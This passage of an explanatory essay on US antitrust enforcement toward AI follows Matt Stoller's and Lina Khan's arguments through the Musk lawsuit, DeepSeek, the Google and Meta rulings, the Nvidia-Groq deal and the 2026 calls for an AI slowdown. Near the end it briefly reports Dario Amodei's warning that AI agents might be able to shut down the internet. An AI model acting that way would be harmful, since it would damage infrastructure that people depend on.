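Stoller added that actions like these took years of preparation by "a small corner of Bidenworld," crediting a few officials rather than the whole administration. The lawsuits plausibly took years to prepare, but the AI inquiry took less than one, and Ferguson had cited its speed as a reason to draw few conclusions from it.

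"Roadmap" is a fair word for the staff's report. They identified the terms worth investigating and wrote that a fuller analysis "could be done using traditional antitrust tools and principles." But a startup or a state attorney general often could not tell from the public version which company to sue. The people best placed to investigate further had access to the unredacted documents and worked at an agency that Ferguson was about to lead. Seven months later, the law firm Troutman, in *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), still called the report's significance uncertain.

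### The filing in Musk's lawsuit

Stoller also described the two agencies as supporting Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Musk, who helped found OpenAI, had asked a federal judge in California for a preliminary injunction, an order that would restrain the companies before trial. The Department of Justice (DOJ) and FTC submitted their *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025) to the judge on January 10. By then Kanter had left the DOJ, and the filing listed his acting successor, Doha Mekki, first among the department's lawyers. The FTC lawyers it listed included Katherine Van Dyck, who had defended Khan in 2023 as a lawyer at Stoller's organization.

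The agencies said they took no position on Musk's facts or on whether he should get his injunction, but they sided with him on several disputed points of law. One concerned Section 8 of the Clayton Act, which bars the same person from serving as a director or officer of two competing companies. Reid Hoffman had sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI until 2023, and the Microsoft executive Deannah Templeton had been a nonvoting observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024. The defendants argued that the claim was moot because both had left. The agencies answered that a resignation alone does not settle such a claim, since the companies might do the same thing again or still hold each other's confidential information. They added that an observer can sometimes count as a director.

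Musk also alleged that OpenAI and Microsoft had told investors not to fund rivals such as his company, xAI. The agencies explained that a boycott can be illegal even if a customer organizes it, as long as competitors have also agreed among themselves. They added that defendants can't excuse a boycott by showing that the victim found money elsewhere.

So Stoller's description was right about the law but too strong about the case. Ferguson (2025) also described the case too strongly. His *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* used the words "Supporting Elon Musk" in the title, and he was glad that the FTC was "defending the interests of an American citizen" after what he called a multiyear war against Musk.

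A footnote in the filing is more relevant to Stoller's argument. Musk had asked in his papers whether Microsoft and OpenAI had carried out "an unregulated merger," which is close to what Stoller meant by a "quasi-merger" in 2024. The agencies replied that this was a factual question and that they took no position on it "at this time." The FTC had by then been studying the partnership for almost a year.

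In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers denied Musk's request for a preliminary injunction (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, 2025). She found that xAI had supported its boycott claim mainly with three news articles and could not produce a declaration from a single investor confirming it. xAI had meanwhile raised more than $11 billion. She also found that Microsoft's large investment in OpenAI did not in itself show that the two had agreed on a boycott. A jury rejected Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

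### DeepSeek

On January 26, nine days after his thread, Stoller made a new argument for Khan, saying that DeepSeek's AI models showed she had been right. DeepSeek, a company that grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, had released models that rivaled the best American ones, apparently at a small fraction of the cost. Stoller argued that giant companies protected from competition pursue monopoly and political power and neglect building.

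Others expressed the same idea. Drop Site News' *DeepSeek just proved Lina Khan right* argued that American technology companies had grown "fat and happy inside their castles." It also noted that the widely quoted cost of about $6 million left out research and development.

Khan made a similar argument in the New York Times on February 4, after Trump had replaced her as chair. In *Stop Worshiping the American Tech Giants*, Khan (2025) called DeepSeek "the canary in the coal mine," a warning that weak competition at home leaves American companies exposed to Chinese rivals. She cited Boeing as a cautionary example. Washington treated it as a national champion and allowed it to absorb its last American competitor in 1997, a merger she blamed for much of the damage to the company's culture. For AI, she cited the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google's researchers published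 it in 2017, but Khan wrote that the company made little use of it until some of those researchers left to join or start other companies.

The transformer is good evidence for Stoller and Sharda's 2023 theory that a monopolist has less reason than a newcomer to develop an invention. DeepSeek is weaker evidence, because the American models it was chasing came in large part from OpenAI and Anthropic, which were the sort of young outsiders that Khan praises. The giants were also building physical capacity. The FTC staff had just reported that Microsoft spent $19 billion on capital projects in one quarter of 2024, nearly all of it on cloud computing and AI. Stoller could answer that spending is not the same as inventing, and that DeepSeek had made some of that money look wasted. But to show that a lack of competition caused the waste, he would need a comparison with a more competitive American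 AI industry, which doesn't exist.

Mark Jamison of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, drew the opposite lesson. In *DeepSeek's Direct Challenge to Antitrust Orthodoxy*, a reply to Khan, Jamison (2025) argued that Khan and her allies had said newcomers could not match the giants' data and computing power, and that DeepSeek then did so without the government's help. Jamison concluded that barriers which seem insurmountable "are always temporary." The objection applies to Stoller too.

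This seriously weakens one part of Khan's case. In 2023 she warned that a handful of companies controlled the raw materials of AI and could use them to decide which businesses succeeded. In 2025 she treated DeepSeek as proof that the industry had exaggerated how much money and computing power AI needed. If AI needed less of both, she had also exaggerated those companies' control over it.

But Jamison claims too much. He himself says that DeepSeek reportedly exploited loopholes in American AI platforms and that fundamental advances still take a great deal of computing power. That would let a company follow the leaders cheaply, but becoming a leader would still be very expensive. DeepSeek was also building in China, so its success is weak evidence of what an American startup could do while depending on Microsoft or Amazon for computing power and money. Jamison also extends the lesson to search,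 but Stoller and Sharda had said the barrier there was Google's contracts with phone makers and browsers, and cheaper model training doesn't change who holds those contracts.

### The record when they left

The enforcers' general record was better in January 2025 than when Stoller defended it in 2023, and "winning cases" had gone from the weakest part of his defense to one of the stronger parts. The DOJ had won its monopolization case over Google search, and in 2024 judges had blocked JetBlue's purchase of Spirit Airlines, the merger of the fashion groups Tapestry and Capri, and Kroger's purchase of the rival grocer Albertsons.

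Outside commentators still disagreed mostly about what antitrust is for. Drop Site News described Khan as a "folk hero" who had seen that monopoly would eventually hurt the monopolists too. Jamison thought the Biden team had gone down a "rabbit hole" and that breaking up the large companies would stifle their work on AI. The Lexington Institute called Khan reckless. None of them could point to an AI case the enforcers had won or lost.

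When Khan's time as chair ended on January 20, neither the FTC nor the DOJ had sued over an AI partnership or over the way Nvidia sold its AI chips. The FTC had sued to stop Nvidia from buying Arm, but that was in 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT. The closest either agency came to challenging an AI partnership in court was in the Google search case, which the first Trump administration had filed. In November 2024, while Kanter still ran its Antitrust Division, the DOJ asked Judge Mehta for remedies that would have made Google give up its stake in Anthropic.

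## February 2025 to December 2026: what survived under the Trump administration

In March 2025, the Trump administration's DOJ dropped Kanter's demand that Google sell its stake in Anthropic and told Judge Mehta it wanted only advance notice of Google's future AI investments. Other parts of Khan's and Kanter's approach lasted longer, including their merger guidelines and their suspicion of deals built to escape premerger review. But neither the DOJ nor the FTC is known to have filed a new competition case about AI by early December 2026.

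### The guidelines and the open investigations

In February 2025 Ferguson, by then chair of the FTC, told his staff to keep using the merger guidelines that the two agencies had adopted in December 2023. He argued that guidelines rewritten after every election would be of little use to companies or courts. Under one of the guidelines, a minority investor that doesn't control a company can still harm competition if it can influence the company's decisions or see its confidential information. The FTC staff had found signs of both in the AI partnerships, so keeping the guidelines preserved a theory for a lawsuit, though nobody brought one.

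In February 2026, a federal judge threw out the more detailed premerger form that the FTC had unanimously adopted under Khan in October 2024, PYMNTS reported. The ruling mattered less for AI than for ordinary mergers, because companies mostly did not have to report AI partnerships and reverse acquihires anyway.

The FTC's investigation of Microsoft continued into 2025 under Ferguson. Neither that investigation nor the DOJ's original investigation of Nvidia has led to a known lawsuit. The agencies often close investigations without announcing it, so it is unclear whether either one is still active.

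In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Khan's Section 6(b) inquiry had asked the same two companies about their investors and contracts. The 2026 subpoenas more closely resemble the consumer protection letter her FTC sent OpenAI in 2023, and they provide little evidence of whether her competition work on AI continued.

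### Google, Meta and the speed of the market

Mehta announced his remedies in the search case on September 2, 2025. He ordered data sharing and an end to exclusive contracts, both of which Stoller and Sharda had suggested in 2023, but refused the breakup they had also suggested. His ban on exclusive contracts covered Google's Gemini chatbot as well as its search engine. FGS Global, a communications consultancy, quotes his warning that Google could not use "the same anticompetitive playbook" for generative AI, and calls this a big concession to the government.

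But AI also helped Google. DLA Piper's *Federal court orders remedies in Google antitrust case* (2025) explains that generative AI's growing threat to Google's dominance was a key reason for Judge Mehta's measured approach. Stoller and Sharda had warned against this reasoning in 2023, but by 2025 the facts were less favorable to them. Mehta devoted most of his findings to what had changed since the 2023 trial, especially that people were using language models instead of search engines.

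Critics of the ruling objected most that it still lets Google pay to be the default search engine. Apple alone had been receiving roughly $20 billion a year. Sharma (2025), in *US Court's Remedies Not Enough Given Google Can Continue to Pay*, pointed out that Google can also pay to make its AI services the default, and that Mehta conceded in his opinion how little the phone makers' new freedom may change. If Stoller and Sharda were right that distribution decides who wins, this is a serious gap, because a startup with a better chatbot can now make Apple an offer but has to outbid Google.

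Melamed (2025), in *Appraising the Google Search Antitrust Remedies*, defended the decision as careful and agreed with the refusal to order a breakup, but found inconsistencies in how Mehta ended the unlawful contracts. Stoller's organization, the American Economic Liberties Project, objected angrily in *DOJ & States Must Appeal Judge Mehta’s Act of Judicial Cowardice* (2025) that Google had kept Chrome, Android and its data advantage, and could still use Gemini to favor its own services. Ingram, in *The Google decision isn't popular but it's the right one*, counted Stoller among the ruling's critics. Both Google and the government appealed in early 2026.

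In November 2025 the FTC lost its monopolization case against Meta. The first Trump administration had sued over the purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, and Khan's FTC rewrote the complaint after Judge James Boasberg dismissed the first version. Boasberg ruled that the FTC had to prove Meta was currently a monopolist, regardless of whether it had been one before. He found that Meta was not, because it competed with TikTok and YouTube. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

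The Meta case was about social media, but it would worry anyone planning a monopolization case over AI. It took almost five years to reach a verdict, and leading AI models can lose their position in months. Khan's supporters can cite the outcome as a reason to act when a deal is made, the lesson she drew from Facebook in 2023. Her critics can answer that TikTok became a rival to Meta without a court breaking Meta up.

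### Reverse acquihires and the Groq deal

Ferguson took up Khan's concern about reverse acquihires a year after he replaced her. On January 16, 2026, he said the FTC was beginning to examine such deals to make sure they were not "an attempt to get around" premerger review, Reuters reported in *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Khan's FTC had investigated Microsoft's deal with Inflection on the same theory. *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mintz, described these deals as an increasingly common way for big companies to get scarce AI talent.

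Ferguson also blamed the Biden administration's aggressive enforcement for prompting companies to find this workaround, according to Asianet Newsable's *US FTC To Reportedly Closely Review Big Tech Talent Deals From Startups*. Brian Albrecht had argued something similar about partnerships in 2024, and Khan's staff had partly agreed.

The later deals complicate that explanation. On February 4, Democratic Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal urged both agencies to investigate recent reverse acquihires (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). They cited Meta's $14 billion deal with the data company Scale AI, Google's $2.4 billion deal with the coding startup Windsurf, and Nvidia's deal with the chip designer Groq. All three came after Khan had left. If companies had used these structures mainly because they feared her, the deals should have become rarer or smaller. Instead, each was several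 times the size of Microsoft's roughly $650 million deal with Inflection. The companies may still have feared the agencies, since Ferguson had kept the merger guidelines. They may also simply have liked being able to hire a team within days instead of waiting months for a review.

Groq is the most important of the three for antitrust because it competed with Nvidia. It designs chips for inference, which means running a trained model. On December 24, 2025, the companies announced that Nvidia would pay for a non-exclusive license to Groq's chip designs and hire several of its leaders, including its founder, Jonathan Ross. The price was $20 billion according to Warren and Blumenthal (2026), who wrote to Nvidia's chief executive in March to ask for the terms. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) put it at $17 billion.

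The senators quoted a description of the deal as giving Nvidia "all of Groq's assets," and thought the companies had structured it to evade regulators. A purchase of Groq's assets at that price would clearly have required premerger review. Nvidia's best argument that it bought no assets is that a non-exclusive license leaves Groq free, at least on paper, to sell the same designs to someone else. How much that freedom matters depends on whether Groq can still develop and sell chips without the people who left.

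The DOJ, which had taken responsibility for Nvidia under the 2024 clearance agreement, opened an investigation shortly after the announcement. By September 2026 it had sent Nvidia a formal request for information, according to the New York Times report that Reuters summarized. Nvidia's spokesperson called Groq's story "a prime example of the American system working as designed." Neither the DOJ's investigation nor Ferguson's review of acquihires has produced a known result.

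The government would have a better case over Groq than it had over Inflection, because Nvidia was paying a rival in a business Nvidia already dominated. The DOJ would still need to show that Groq would probably have taken meaningful sales from Nvidia on its own. The size of the payment suggests that Nvidia valued the technology highly, but it does not show whether Nvidia wanted to use it or to keep it from becoming a threat.

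### Stoller and Gail Slater

Trump chose Gail Slater to lead the Antitrust Division, and Stoller welcomed her nomination. The Senate confirmed Slater in March 2025, and she inherited the Google case and the Nvidia investigation. She had left the post by February 12, 2026.

Stoller had soured on Slater by then. "I have not been a fan of Gail Slater," he wrote on X that day, in a post that Common Dreams reprinted. He added that things had been bad under her and could get worse. He was harsher about the people above her, calling the administration's antitrust policy "a pay-to-play scheme orchestrated by lobbyists" in a statement for the American Economic Liberties Project's *Economic Liberties Calls For Congressional Investigation of Corruption at Bondi DOJ* (2026). He also urged Slater to reveal what she knew about meddling in several merger reviews, including that of Hewlett Packard Enterprise's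 purchase of Juniper Networks, which the DOJ had sued to block before settling.

Other accounts support at least the outline of this. Semafor's *US government's antitrust chief ousted* (2026) reported that Slater had lost a series of fights with senior officials who wanted lighter enforcement, most recently over settlement talks with Live Nation, the owner of Ticketmaster. *Big Business Has Pam Bondi Fire Trump's Antitrust Chief* alleged that Attorney General Pam Bondi and her deputy, Todd Blanche, had often overruled Slater at the request of a lobbyist who represented Live Nation. It also said Slater had achieved little and handled internal politics badly.

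Gilman, a critic of the New Brandeis movement, was more openly sorry to see her go, calling her departure a shame in Truth on the Market's *Antitrust at the Agencies*. He thinks, according to PYMNTS, that the campaign against the big technology companies has often rested on thin evidence, but he worried about how the Antitrust Division would function after such conflicts.

Stoller told Common Dreams that in 2029 Congress should automatically undo every major merger of the Trump years and break up companies whose monopolization cases the government had settled. He said the next Justice Department should jail the lawyers, bankers and lobbyists involved. He also attacked the department's March 2026 settlement with Live Nation. These disputes were not about AI, but the Justice Department will also decide what happens with Groq.

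### Competition among AI developers

In August 2026 Ferguson called competition among developers of large language models "pretty ferocious," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). Stoller agreed the following month, writing in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (2026) that AI companies were "competing fiercely with each other" and with cheaper Chinese models that anyone could download. He noted that OpenAI had just cut its prices.

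That counts against the more confident warnings of 2023, such as the Open Markets Institute's. Khan's FTC had worried about the independence of two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. By September 2026 Stoller expected Anthropic to go public at a valuation of several trillion dollars. Its investors had influence over it but had not stopped it from becoming a giant in its own right.

Antimonopolists reply that the market for models is the wrong place to look for monopoly power. In another passage from September, reproduced in Belshaw's *Big Tech & AI* (2026), Stoller called the companies that run the largest data centers "illegal monopolists." Ferguson came close to this position, since he saw the greatest risks to competition in chips, electrical power and construction. Law360's *FTC Focus* (2026) quoted the FTC as "very carefully monitoring" AI's inputs. The Trump FTC had kept this part of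 Khan's 2023 analysis and added electricity and construction to the list of inputs.

Some in the antimonopoly camp also doubted that the rival AI companies were really competing. Fortune's *AI rivals like OpenAI, Nvidia, and Oracle are collaborating to build Stargate* (2025) presented a Yale expert's argument that Stargate, a joint data center project, violates antitrust law. The objection would be strong if the partners could have built competing data centers separately. But if none of them would have built as much alone, the project adds computing power that the industry badly wants, and a court would probably count that in its favor.

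The AI companies' losses are a better reason to distrust the present competition. Stoller thought it unclear whether they had a sustainable business, since they had raised hundreds of billions of dollars and were probably still unprofitable. Customers benefit from a price war while investors pay for it, but some of the companies may not survive it. David Dayen, who hosts a podcast on monopoly with Stoller, argued in *Will an AI Slowdown Tank the Economy?* (2026) that a slowdown in AI development would help the developers financially, and that the public had lost sight of this amid the developers' warnings about human extinction.

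### The request for an exemption

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a slowdown on September 12, 2026, a day after Stoller published his essay. He also asked for an antitrust exemption so that rivals could coordinate the slowdown. He warned that AI agents might be able to shut down the internet in as little as six months.

Amodei needed to ask because Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A promise among the leading developers to delay better products looks a lot like an agreement to limit output, and a good motive may not make the promise legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger public safety. But Amodei's problem is real, because a developer that slows down alone may lose its customers to one that doesn't, which would make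 nobody safer.

Without naming Anthropic, Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thought the regulations would keep new companies out while the exemption let the established ones stop competing. He said this was his personal opinion and that Trump would set the policy. By October AI companies had taken their request for an exemption to Congress and federal regulators, and the administration was calling it "moat-digging," according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

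His suspicion is reasonable, especially given Dayen's point about the companies' finances, but it does not answer the safety argument. Congress could avoid much of the antitrust problem by setting limits itself, because companies that each obey a law do not need an agreement with one another. Ferguson's worry about barriers to entry would still apply to badly designed limits. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors the narrower question of whether existing law can already accommodate genuine safety cooperation or the agencies need to issue clearer guidance.

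Stoller has made no known comment on the exemption itself. In *Organized Money* on September 22, Dayen and Stoller (2026) discussed what the AI companies want, under the tagline "All the money in the world, and absolutely no liability." In his essay, Stoller had accused AI executives of engineering "a slow-motion panic," though he granted that the technology was improving and that some dangerous events had occurred.

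Stoller's own remedy was to enforce existing laws, as Khan had proposed in 2023, but his emphasis had shifted from antitrust to criminal law. In the passages Belshaw reproduced, he wrote that OpenAI had admitted in court documents to getting around newspaper paywalls to collect text, and he argued that prosecutors could charge the company. He did not expect them to. Blanche, now attorney general, had just said that the Justice Department leaned strongly against suing AI companies. Stoller also blamed a consensus among judges that it was ridiculous to impose serious legal obligations on such companies. He would not oppose new rules or agencies, but thought the same attitude would defeat them.

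This plausibly explains why the law has had so little effect on the largest companies, and it fits the Google remedies fairly well. It is less convincing as an answer to Amodei. Prosecutors can charge a company that breaks into a website, but racing to build a more powerful model is generally legal, and more competition could speed up the race.

Stoller saw private lawsuits and state enforcement as possible alternatives to federal enforcement. One private suit followed within days. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) reported on September 21 that the plaintiffs accused the four companies of coordinating a slowdown, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers. The plaintiffs will need evidence of an actual agreement, and executives' public calls for everyone to slow down do not necessarily prove one. Musk's boycott claim against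 OpenAI and Microsoft faltered in 2025 over the same kind of proof.
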